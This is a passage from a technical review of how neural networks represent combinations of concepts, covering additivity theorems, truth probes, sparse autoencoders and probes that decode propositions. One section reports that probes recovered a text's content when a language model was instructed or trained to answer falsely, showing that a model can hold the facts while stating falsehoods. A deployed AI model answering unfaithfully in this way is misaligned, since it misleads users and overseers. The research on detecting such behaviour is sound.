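blue circle: (−1, 1, −0.5)

blue square: (−1, −1, 0.5).

This code is not additive. But if we leave out the blue square as before, the maximum-margin readout gives it a score of −⅓, which has the correct sign. By symmetry, the readouts for colour and shape classify the missing object correctly whichever one we leave out. If the third coordinate is ±ε instead, the blue square's score is (2ε² − 1)/(2ε² + 1), which stays negative, and so correct, until ε reaches about 0.71. At ε = 1 all four objects are equally far apart, as in the one-axis code, and the score is again +⅓.

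So with this way of training, readouts can work on unseen combinations even when the code is only roughly additive. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They argue that without it, boundaries could pass arbitrarily close to the data and could change completely with a new training set. That is a good reason to want some stability, but the boundaries in the example are not that extreme, and its readouts differ only moderately from one training set to another.

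The theorem also requires success on every valid training set. If the researcher always trained on the three objects other than the blue square, the blue square's vector could have any two negative coordinates, such as (−0.1, −7), and the colour and shape readouts from the additive code would still classify it correctly. Uselis and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers train an encoder once, on one dataset. But some training sets contain too little information for any code to work. If the only training objects are a red circle and a blue square, the readout for the additive code is ½h₁ + ½h₂, which gives the other two objects a score of 0.

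The requirement of right angles comes from the training method. Suppose colour adds (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and shape adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1). This code is additive, but its difference vectors are not at right angles:

red circle: (2, 1)

red square: (0, −1)

blue circle: (0, 1)

blue square: (−2, −1).

If we leave out the blue circle, the maximum-margin readout is h₁ + 1, which gives the blue circle a score of 1 and wrongly classifies it as red. A researcher who knew the code was additive could avoid this mistake by adding the vectors for the red circle and the blue square and subtracting the vector for the red square. The result is (0, 1), the vector for the blue circle. Uselis and colleagues make a similar point about concepts with many values, where one can build correct readouts from the concept vectors even if ordinary training would not find them.

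A nonlinear decoder can read unseen combinations from vehicles that are not additive. Factoring 1200 recovers "Birds chase dogs" from the Gödel code even if the decoder was never trained on that number. Uselis and colleagues count all of a nonlinear decoder's layers except the last linear one as part of the encoder, so the theorem applies to the vector that enters the last layer. If those earlier layers belong to the researcher's probe, the probe may have computed the additive vector, and the network's own activations need not be additive.

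Finally, the theorem covers only concepts with two values. For concepts with more, Uselis and colleagues rely on experiments in which they trained vectors and readouts together from random starting points, with up to 96 values per concept. In most cases, a sum of concept vectors accounted for at least 70% of the variation. This suggests that ordinary training often favours a roughly additive code, but it does not prove that decoding unseen combinations requires one.

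### How additive are real vision models?

Uselis and colleagues then surveyed trained vision models to see how close they come to the ideal. The models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The researchers used three datasets that combine concepts systematically. One, PUG-Animal, has 39,168 images, one for each combination of 68 characters, 64 settings, three sizes and three textures.

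The vector for each concept value was the average embedding of all the images with that value. The score was the share of the variation between images that a sum of these vectors reproduced, after discarding directions that the probes did not use and rescaling the rest so that a few strong directions could not dominate. A perfectly additive code would score 1. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a randomly initialised model between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. Difference vectors for separate concepts were nearly perpendicular in the trained models, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is perpendicular), compared with 0.32 in the random model.

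They also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. Models with more additive embeddings had more accurate probes on all three datasets, and the random model scored lowest on both measures. The correlation held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%.

These results support the theorem's general picture but not its strict conclusion. A correlation across models doesn't show that additivity causes the better accuracy, since better training could improve both. The trend also flattens where accuracy is near its maximum, especially on two of the datasets. Probes seem able to decode nearly all unseen combinations from embeddings that are still far from perfectly additive, as in the example with a weak exclusive-or.

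### Testing across conditions in the brain

Several years before the theorem, the neuroscientists Bernardi and colleagues called this kind of test cross-condition generalisation. For colour, one would train a linear decoder to separate red from blue using only circles, test it on squares, and average the accuracy over all such ways of dividing the conditions. They say the variable is in an abstract format if the accuracy is higher than it would be if the conditions had random positions. Ordinary held-out testing is easier because it uses new recordings from the conditions the decoder was trained on.

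They applied the test to recordings of 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, made while monkeys performed the two-context task. In one of the prefrontal areas, an ordinary decoder could identify the context with about 90% accuracy just after an image appeared, but a decoder trained on some conditions and tested on others performed at chance. Before the image appeared, the context was in an abstract format in all three areas.

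Cross-condition generalisation for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by about 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly, but its average drops were not much smaller, at 0.05 to 0.07, and the estimates were much noisier. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that the monkeys relied on the abstract format than the difference in significance suggests.

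In a simulation, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder could read all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer, with close to 100% accuracy, but only the two divisions that the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test.

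A related measure, the parallelism score, compares directions instead of accuracy. For colour, it is the cosine of the angle between the difference vector for circles and the difference vector for squares. It is 1 in the additive code, 0 in the one-axis code and 0.6 in the code with a weak exclusive-or. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an approximate formula for how this cosine, α, affects a probe trained in one condition and tested in another:

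error ≈ Φ(−sα).

Here s is half the distance between the two groups in the test condition, divided by the spread of the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If s is 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 12% when α is 0.6 and 50% when α is 0. A negative α makes the probe worse than guessing. The formula applies when the researcher re-centres the scores for the new condition. Without re-centring, a shift of all the test vectors could cause further errors.

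According to Yang and colleagues, only the exclusive-or component can lower α when there are two concepts. In their experiment with an image network, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Partial generalisation may therefore be the normal result of training, with the additive code as a limiting case.

In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people playing a game in which they chased virtual prey. The same hippocampal neurons responded to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to where the player was looking, so generalisation did not depend on a separate set of neurons for each. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that language models improved on a test of inference after being trained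 only to have a more parallel geometry, with no language task. This is some evidence that the geometry contributes to inference rather than only correlating with it.

### Networks that handle new combinations themselves

A decoder's success on unseen combinations is different from the network's own success on them, but the two may be connected. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks on families of tasks with shared components. In their main example, each task was a mathematical function built by adding a few weight matrices from a fixed collection. They held some combinations of matrices out of training and found that larger networks trained on more tasks could also perform the held-out tasks.

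They also varied how the network was told which task to do and trained linear readouts to recover the task's components. The table gives results for tasks that combined three of 16 matrices. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

| Description of the task | Components read from the description | Components read from the third hidden layer | Network's performance on held-out tasks |
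|---|---|---|---|
| List of components | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A few examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear readout could recover nothing useful from the description, but it could recover most of the components from the hidden layer, even for held-out tasks. The network had put them into a linearly readable form without being trained to do so. When Redhardt and colleagues instead gave networks the plain list, which is already linearly readable, the components were no longer linearly readable in the deeper layers of the networks that failed on held-out tasks.

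Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a network performs nearly all tasks correctly, and different tasks seldom have the same answers, then some decoder can identify the components from the task description. The decoder need not be linear. It could, for example, compare the network's answers with the correct answers for every possible task and pick the best match. The evidence that the components are linearly readable is experimental, and linear readability does not imply that the code is additive.

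The connection was weaker in image generators. Redhardt and colleagues asked four of them for unusual combinations, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes, and tried to decode the components of each request from the generator's activations. The generators more often produced a correct image for types of request whose components were easier to decode, but ease of decoding accounted for only 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model.

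### Truth and negation

Probes for truth are a harder case because the unseen combination involves a logical operation, negation, instead of a new pairing of colour and shape. A researcher trains a linear probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", labelled true or false, and tests it on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Both kinds of statement draw on the same knowledge, but in 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes from earlier work failed on negated statements.

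*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains the failure with two directions. Along a general truth direction, true and false statements separate in the same way with or without "not". Along a polarity-sensitive direction, the separation reverses when the statement is negated. In a simplified version with two coordinates, the vectors are

true, without "not": (g, s)

false, without "not": (−g, −s)

true, with "not": (g, −s)

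false, with "not": (−g, s).

The second coordinate is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it may track whether the city and country belong together. In terms of the earlier examples, it is an exclusive-or of truth and negation. A probe trained only on statements without "not" has weights proportional to (g, s), and it gives a true negated statement a score of g² − s². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if g is larger than s, and gets every one wrong if s is larger.

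The newest results suggest that both cases occur in the same network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance as the probability that a probe scores a true statement higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements, but their performance on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, they worked well on both.

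The relative strength of the two directions changed in step with this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction was stronger. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier two-direction picture captured a transition in the model's processing. If we treat these percentages as s² and g², the simplified code predicts reversed answers at layer 7 and a recovery after layer 12, which is roughly what happened.

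*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that generalisation to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The results across layers also suggest that the probe alone doesn't explain the failures, since the same kind of probe failed at some layers of a model and succeeded at others. But the 2025 study counted any score above 0.5 as successful generalisation, which is a low bar for anyone who wants to rely on a truth probe.

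Adding negated statements to the training data usually fixes the problem. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation to other negated statements, and *Truth is Universal* found that it also helped with statements joined by "and" or "or". In the simplified code, the second coordinate no longer separates true from false once the data includes both plain and negated statements, so the trained probe relies only on the first. However, negation is then no longer an unseen combination, so the improved probe shows that truth is linearly readable across both kinds of statement, but not that someone could have found the right direction from plain statements alone.

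Poulis and colleagues found that, even in later layers, probes generalised less well when judging a statement took several steps, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the truth directions and could improve generalisation on factual statements. A truth probe's success on new combinations therefore depends on the model, layer, task and prompt.

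## Decoding which concepts belong together

A truth probe classifies a given statement as true or false. A harder task is to decode the propositions in a text, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from the model's activations. This requires identifying both the concepts in the text and how they combine.

A list of active concepts doesn't show which concepts belong together. "Kill the rats and don't harm the humans" involves the same concepts as "kill the humans and don't harm the rats", including negation, so the list can't distinguish them, even though a concept of negation might seem enough to distinguish Chalmers's pair, "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Similarly, a text in which Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru gives the same list as a text in which Alice lives in Peru and Bob lives in Laos. Five people and five countries can pair up in 120 ways, all of which give the same list.

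### Sparse autoencoders

An ordinary probe needs someone to choose a concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that produces its own candidate concepts from unlabelled activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual design. It has many units, called latents, usually far more than the activation vector has coordinates. It processes a vector h in two steps:

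1. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the latent activations f₁, f₂, …, f_m.
2. The decoder has a learned direction d for each latent, and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b.

In a common version, training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

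over a large sample of activations. The squared term measures how badly ĥ matches h. The term with λ penalises activity, so that most latents are at zero for any given input. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

Each latent is therefore a linear readout trained without labels, which researchers label afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, with about 100 active at a time. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers sees the open-ended list as a major strength of the method, but thinks it suits concepts better than propositions. A few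 latents may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate latent for every proposition.

The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so the method assumes that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few such directions. This is the additive code with a variable weight for each concept. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. It describes the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative. An autoencoder that finds a million meaningful directions supports only the weak version.

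Even if the assumption holds, a list of active latents can omit information carried by their strengths. Suppose the vector for cats is (1, 0), the vector for dogs is (0, 1), and the network doubles the subject's vector before adding the two. Then "cats chase dogs" is (2, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (1, 2). The same two latents are active for both sentences, and only their strengths show which animal is chasing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports a similar case in a small transformer that copies two items in order. The strength of one latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling that latent made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active.

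### One concept with several directions

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that methods of this kind can give misleading results when the network uses a code for ordered structures. Take a simple form of their matrix scheme, in which only the second member of the pair (x, y) is transformed:

z = x + Ay.

Let cats be (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A move the first two coordinates into the last two places. Then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0). An autoencoder trained on many such vectors should find four directions, even though there are only two animals. In general, if m concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors v and A is random, the vectors Av are nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The combined vector z is then a sparse sum of 2m directions, and a good autoencoder will recover all of them. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra directions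 echo features and call the problem feature multiplicity. Lists of three would give 3m directions.

The echo features encode who chases whom, but a researcher who labels each latent by the animal that activates it will label two "cats" and two "dogs", so the two sentences will again produce the same list. More careful labels, such as "cats as subject", would fix this. The autoencoder still would not reveal that two of its latents concern the same animal, because that depends on A. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that matches up many apparently redundant latents. Finding one would be strong evidence for a code of this kind.

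Multiplicity could also make interventions less effective. Suppose v is the direction for toxic language, and a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector, so that a toxic previous word is represented as Av. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt may learn only Av if that word is always harmless. It could predict toxicity well, but subtracting Av from the activations would leave v in place at any word that is itself toxic. The best direction for predicting the network's behaviour would then differ from the best direction for changing it. Several studies had reported such differences, although Wattenberg and Viégas present multiplicity only as a possible explanation.

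They also describe the opposite problem, in which an autoencoder misses structure altogether. In a tensor product code, every pair of concepts can have its own direction, so 10,000 concepts would give 100 million possible directions. Many pairs would be too rare in the training text for an autoencoder to learn. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find, but the combination "inspiring architecture" is not.

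### One latent for several concepts

The penalty on activity can also make an autoencoder merge concepts that the network keeps separate. Suppose red is (1, 0) and triangle is (0, 1), so that a red triangle is (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent for red and another for triangle needs an activation of 1 for each, and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent for red triangles, pointing along the diagonal, needs an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the combined latent if the autoencoder has enough latents. Leask and colleagues point out that with three colours and three shapes, a large autoencoder might learn nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the colours and shapes.

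Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this in about the simplest possible case. Their network compressed two pairs of features, which we can call red and blue, and circle and square, into two hidden units. The hidden layer represented them additively, with colour on one axis and shape on the other. The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonal directions, one for each combination, such as red circle. Of five autoencoders trained with the same settings, only one found even a single original feature. When the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly. When 75% of the examples contained only a colour or only a shape, some found the original features, but not reliably.

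A reader of the post objected that the diagonals were the main directions of variation in the data, so the autoencoders had found a reasonable description of the vectors they received. Anders agreed, and accepted that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones the team had intended. Another reader noted that a different choice of basic features could have produced the same vectors. The two-by-two case is also unusually favourable to combined latents, because it has as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes give 20 features but 100 combinations, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to learn the separate features when each combination is rare.

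The hidden layer in this example was additive, but the autoencoder learned one latent per object, as if the layer used the one-axis code. So a list of unstructured latents is poor evidence that the network's own vehicles lack structure.

Leask and colleagues looked for latents in language models that combine several concepts. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and transferred latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some transferred latents improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others duplicated information it already had. Some of these were close to several of its latents at once, as a direction for blue squares would be close to the directions for blue and for square. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split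 a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger autoencoders are unlikely to converge on one correct list of basic concepts, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

The Einstein example is less clear than the blue square example. "Blue" and "square" together define a blue square, but many people other than Einstein were famous scientists from Germany. Breaking Einstein down into these concepts may reflect only which concepts have similar directions.

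*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two related problems. A latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Or a general latent may remain but stop responding wherever a more specific one can take over. Newer training methods reduce some of these effects. *C²R* (2026) reports less composition than several earlier designs, measured by how close each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour. With three colours and three shapes, this measure would detect composition, because the directions for red triangles and red squares have a cosine of 0.5, while the six separate colour and shape directions have a cosine of 0. But it would miss the case that Anders and colleagues studied, where the diagonals are as far apart as the original axes.

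A more direct test is whether latents combine as concepts do. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "yellow shovel" should include those for "shovel". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that wide enough autoencoders behaved this way on artificial vectors made from 70 known directions. When two features occurred together, the active latents closely matched the union of the latents for each feature alone.

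Using real language models, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and compared the latents active at the noun itself. Many latents that were active for the bare noun switched off as the description grew, although people would say the object was still the same kind of thing. Some of this loss is compatible with an additive code. The word before the noun is "a" in "This is a shovel" and "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for the previous word should change. But whether or not the code is additive, reading the active latents as a list of the object's properties is misleading.

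### A separate probe for each proposition

Supervised probes can decode propositions more directly. To decode "Alice lives in Laos", a researcher can label texts by whether they imply it, then train a yes-or-no probe on the activations. Because the probe treats the proposition as a single label, it could work even if the network's representation had no structure matching the proposition's parts. But covering every pairing of 50 names and 50 countries would take 2,500 probes, and the probe for Alice and Laos would not help decode whether Alice lives in Peru. Chalmers's main objection is that researchers cannot use such probes to discover a proposition that nobody anticipated.

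One way to use fewer probes is to have a single classifier choose among candidate propositions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) did this to decode the contents of beakers in a small text world. It turned each proposition into a sentence, such as one giving the amount and colour of the liquid in a beaker, and encoded the sentence with a language model. The classifier then chose the best state for each beaker from all the possible states. The researcher still has to supply every candidate.

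*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used 100 probes, one for each object that might be in a box. Because the researchers applied them at the word for a particular box, a positive result from the peach probe meant that the peach was in that box. With seven boxes, the 100 probes can cover 700 propositions, because the position in the text determines which box each result is about.

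Accuracy can make a probe look better than it is in this set-up. If each of the seven boxes holds three objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is correct for 18 of the 21 objects mentioned. The same experiments showed that Llama 3.1 70B did not store the contents of all the boxes in the vector for the final word, so a decoder that reads only that vector could not list them, however many probes it had.

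### Finding names and countries, then pairing them

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead used a decoder that first finds the concepts and then tests which of them belong together. Each of their texts gives the country, job and favourite food of each of two people, for a total of six propositions. They trained the probes on simple template sentences. For testing, they had another language model rewrite the same information as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They decoded Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with 5,120-number activation vectors.

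Four linear probes find the concepts, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe has a vector for every possible value. For example, the vector for Laos is the average activation for Laos minus the average for all countries. At each word, the country probe picks the country whose vector gives the highest score, or no country if every score is below a threshold.

To pair the concepts, Feng and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that the vector for a name or attribute is approximately a sum of two parts,

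concept vector + binding vector.

The binding vectors for Alice and Laos match if Alice lives in Laos. In a simplified version with one binding coordinate, Alice and Laos might both have the value 1, and Bob and Peru the value −1. Multiplying the coordinates gives 1 for Alice and Laos and −1 for Alice and Peru. The decoder computes this kind of similarity between each country and each name, then assigns each country to the name with the highest similarity. It does the same for jobs and foods.

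The numbers have no meaning on their own. Bob and Peru could have had 1 instead, as long as Alice and Laos had −1. Wattenberg and Viégas compare binding vectors to the identifiers that link records in a database. They point out that if these vectors are effectively random from one text to the next, as they could be, an autoencoder or an ordinary probe would find no consistent signal.

To find the binding subspace, the part of activation space that holds these vectors, Feng and colleagues used the network's answers:

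1. They took a text about two people and moved the binding vectors for the two names to their midpoint, and likewise for the two countries. The network could then only guess who lived where, and gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
2. They pushed one name's vector by x and the other's by −x, and one country's vector by y and the other's by −y.
3. They asked where each person lived, and recorded the average probability of the correct answers, F(x, y).

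In the simplified version, the answers become correct when x and y have the same sign and reversed when they have opposite signs. A push outside the binding subspace has no such effect. F therefore depends on x and y jointly. Its mixed second derivative, a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, shows which pairs of directions interact. The 50 strongest directions were enough to capture the binding information.

The researchers tested this on texts about three people. When they swapped the parts of two names' vectors that lay in the 50-dimensional subspace, the network answered as if the two people had swapped countries. This also worked for swaps with the third person, although they had calculated the subspace using only texts about two people.

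The table compares three ways to recover the six propositions. The main figure is the share of texts for which the decoder got all six right and added nothing else. The figure in brackets is the average overlap, meaning the number of correct propositions divided by the number in either the decoder's list or the true list.

| Texts | Asking the network questions | Propositional probes | Same probes with a random subspace |
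|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.97 (0.99) | 0.00 (0.33) |
| Short stories | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.00 (0.32) |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 (0.78) | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.00 (0.29) |

The last column measures how well a decoder can do with concepts alone. On template sentences, each concept probe found all the right values in at least 99% of texts, but without the binding subspace the decoder never got all six propositions right. Its overlap of 0.33 is about what guessing would give. If three of the six pairings are right, the decoder's list and the true list share three of the nine distinct propositions they contain. On the Spanish stories, much of the error came from the concept probes, since the food probe was fully right for only 58% of texts.

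The probes did better than questions when the network was instructed or trained to answer falsely. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the average overlap on template sentences fell to 0.49 for questions but stayed at 0.99 for the probes. When Feng and colleagues trained the network to give wrong answers about the Spanish stories, questions recovered nothing, while the probes still had an overlap of 0.68. The researchers take this as evidence that the network can represent a text faithfully and still answer unfaithfully. When texts contradicted stereotypes about the gender of people in certain jobs, the probes were still biased, though less than the network's answers.

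With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and it partly tracked word order. The decoder also has no test for the relation. It treats any country in the text as a place where someone lives, because that is the only relation to countries in these texts. As designed, it would probably return the same proposition for "Alice lives in Laos" and "Alice has never lived in Laos". It can therefore match Alice and Bob to their countries, but it doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

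Chalmers calls the work suggestive because it exploits the structure of propositions, but also highly regimented and far from open-ended. He has two broader concerns about probes. First, training them requires knowing which propositions are true, and this is much harder to know outside artificial worlds. Second, it is not obvious how to extend probes from belief-like states to goals or probabilities, so a probe might find a proposition without showing whether the network has the goal of making it true.

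### Reading relations from distance and direction

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, try to decode the type of relation between entities in a text. Their probe linearly maps activations into a smaller space, where each entity is a point. The distance between two points indicates whether the entities are directly related, and the direction from one to the other indicates the type of relation.

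For the text "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt," an ideal probe might put the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) then means "left of" and (0, 1) means "below". The plane and the shirt, which the text does not relate directly, are farther apart, at √2. Reversing a relation reverses the direction, so the same code could distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

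The probe was tested on texts about five subjects: the order of variables, the layout of objects, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. To prevent the probe from relying on how close entities were in the text, the sentences were shuffled and the activations were read from a list of the entities at the end. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.80. For relation types, it was about 0.50 to 0.70. Probes on a network with random weights scored close to zero. Adding multiples of the learned directions to the activations changed the probability that the model would answer questions correctly, which is some evidence that the model uses those directions.

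These correlations are too weak to produce a reliable list of propositions. Scores also fell as texts mentioned more entities. In texts about metro maps and about people who help or follow one another, the score for relation types dropped by more than half when the text had two more entities. New names affected scores more than new ways of phrasing a relation, which made little difference.

The probe relies on relations fitting into a flat space where directions can be added, and some relations don't fit. If m is the direction from a person to their mother and f the direction to their father, then the mother's father is at m + f and the father's mother is at f + m, which are the same point because the order of addition doesn't matter. Mutual relations are also a problem. If the pilot helps the teacher and the teacher helps the pilot, the two directions cancel in the probe's training target.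 Diego-Simón and colleagues still tested family trees and metro maps, to see whether the code might hold within small neighbourhoods.

### Translating activations into a symbolic code

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to translate activations into a code they designed. In the code, each of 2,996 concepts has a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry binds them, and multiplying the result by one of them again returns the other. For example, with only four entries, if Mexico is (1, −1, 1, −1) and peso is (1, 1, −1, −1), the bound pair is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying this by Mexico gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is peso.

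Language models received analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:" with the last word missing. The translator, which has between 55 and 71 million weights, received a summary of the activations at the last position. For this example, it was trained to produce the sum of the bound pairs Denmark–krone and Mexico–peso, with each entry rounded to 1 or −1. On held-out examples, the best translator's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct code and matched 94% of its entries. A translator trained on shuffled activations reached a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

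They then tested the probe on sentences such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". On average across six language models, the probe recovered the missing word in 83% of cases, recovered both the missing word and its partner (such as peso and Mexico) in 76%, and found nothing in 12%. On mathematical analogies, it found nothing in about 90% of cases.

The test sentences had a new form but reused the word pairs from training. A translator of this size might therefore have itself learned that the peso is Mexico's currency, and needed only to detect Mexico and the topic of currency in the activations. This makes the high scores weaker evidence that the language model had bound the two concepts. Llama 4 Scout ranked the right word first in only 8% of cases, while the probe recovered both words in 79%. Part of that gap arose because the model often predicted a space instead of a word.

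The code also ignores order, since multiplying the vectors for cats and dogs gives the same result in either order. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a standard remedy for such codes, which is to rearrange the entries of one vector in a fixed way before binding.

### What structure makes possible

A separate probe for each proposition needs only some usable difference between the activations when the proposition holds and when it does not. The method of Feng and colleagues also requires that the vector for Laos contain roughly the same concept vector regardless of who lives there, and that binding vectors match according to one rule for all names and countries. Together these conditions give a general way to build the vehicles for a pair and to recover its members, which is close to van Gelder's functional compositionality. The parts need not occupy separate registers, and the vehicle for the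 whole proposition spans the activations at two or more words.

In return, the decoder can output propositions for which it has no dedicated probe. With 50 each of names, countries, jobs and foods, it would need 200 concept vectors and one binding subspace to cover the 7,500 propositions that pair a name with a country, job or food, including pairs that never occurred together in its training texts. The polar probe similarly avoids needing a separate probe for each proposition if a relation has the same direction for every pair of entities. The hyperdimensional probe's designers specify the structure of its output, so the language model's activations only need to contain enough information for the translator to work. But to translate unfamiliar pairs correctly, the translator would also have to rely on some regularity in the activations.

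The propositional and hyperdimensional probes are open-ended only within a fixed vocabulary, and the polar probe only within a fixed set of relations. Autoencoders can find concepts that nobody chose in advance, but they do not in general show which concepts belong together. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with binding probes, but notes that much work remains. The combination would work best if each latent stood for one concept wherever that concept occurred. Researchers would first have to split latents for "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle", and match separate latents for cats as subject and cats as object as the same concept.

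## Testing whether the vehicle is built from parts

A probe for who lives where decodes a content from a network's activations. Researchers can also try to predict the activations from the content, which they call encoding. Decoding can be accurate for a network when encoding is not, and vice versa.

In the earlier code for 100 coloured shapes, a linear readout decodes colour perfectly from the first coordinate, and the other nine are arbitrary numbers. Knowing an object's colour therefore lets us predict only one of its ten coordinates. If the arbitrary numbers vary as much as the first coordinate, colour accounts for a tenth of the variation in the vectors. If they range ten times as widely, colour accounts for about 0.1%, even though the readout still works perfectly.

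In the plain additive code, by contrast, the words in a sentence determine its vector exactly, but no decoder can recover who chases whom.

Whether a vehicle is compositional depends on how it encodes content. One can test this by proposing parts and a rule for combining them, computing the vectors they imply, and comparing those with the network's actual vectors. Successful decoding shows only that the vectors for different contents differ in a way the decoder can use, which is also true of the one-axis code and the numbered list.

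*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) turns the encoding question into a score for how well a second model can reproduce a network's vectors when it has to build each one from a set of primitives. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) defines compositionality more abstractly, in terms of compression. A representation is highly compositional if it is hard to describe on its own but easy to describe as a simple function of its parts. The first condition rules out trivial cases, such as a network that gives every sentence the same vector. On this definition, a representation has its parts whether or not anyone has found them, so a researcher who fails to fit a code may have tried the wrong parts.

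### How much each concept contributes

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) introduced an encoding probe and compared it with ordinary probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These accuracies don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in number of labels.

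The encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activation vector from a list of features, including the speaker, the speech sound, acoustic measurements, grammar and word meaning. Its error is the share of the variation in the vectors that it fails to predict. To measure each feature's contribution, the researchers removed it, refitted the regression and recorded how much the error rose. In the same speech model, removing the speech sound raised the error more than removing the speaker, although the speaker was easier to decode.

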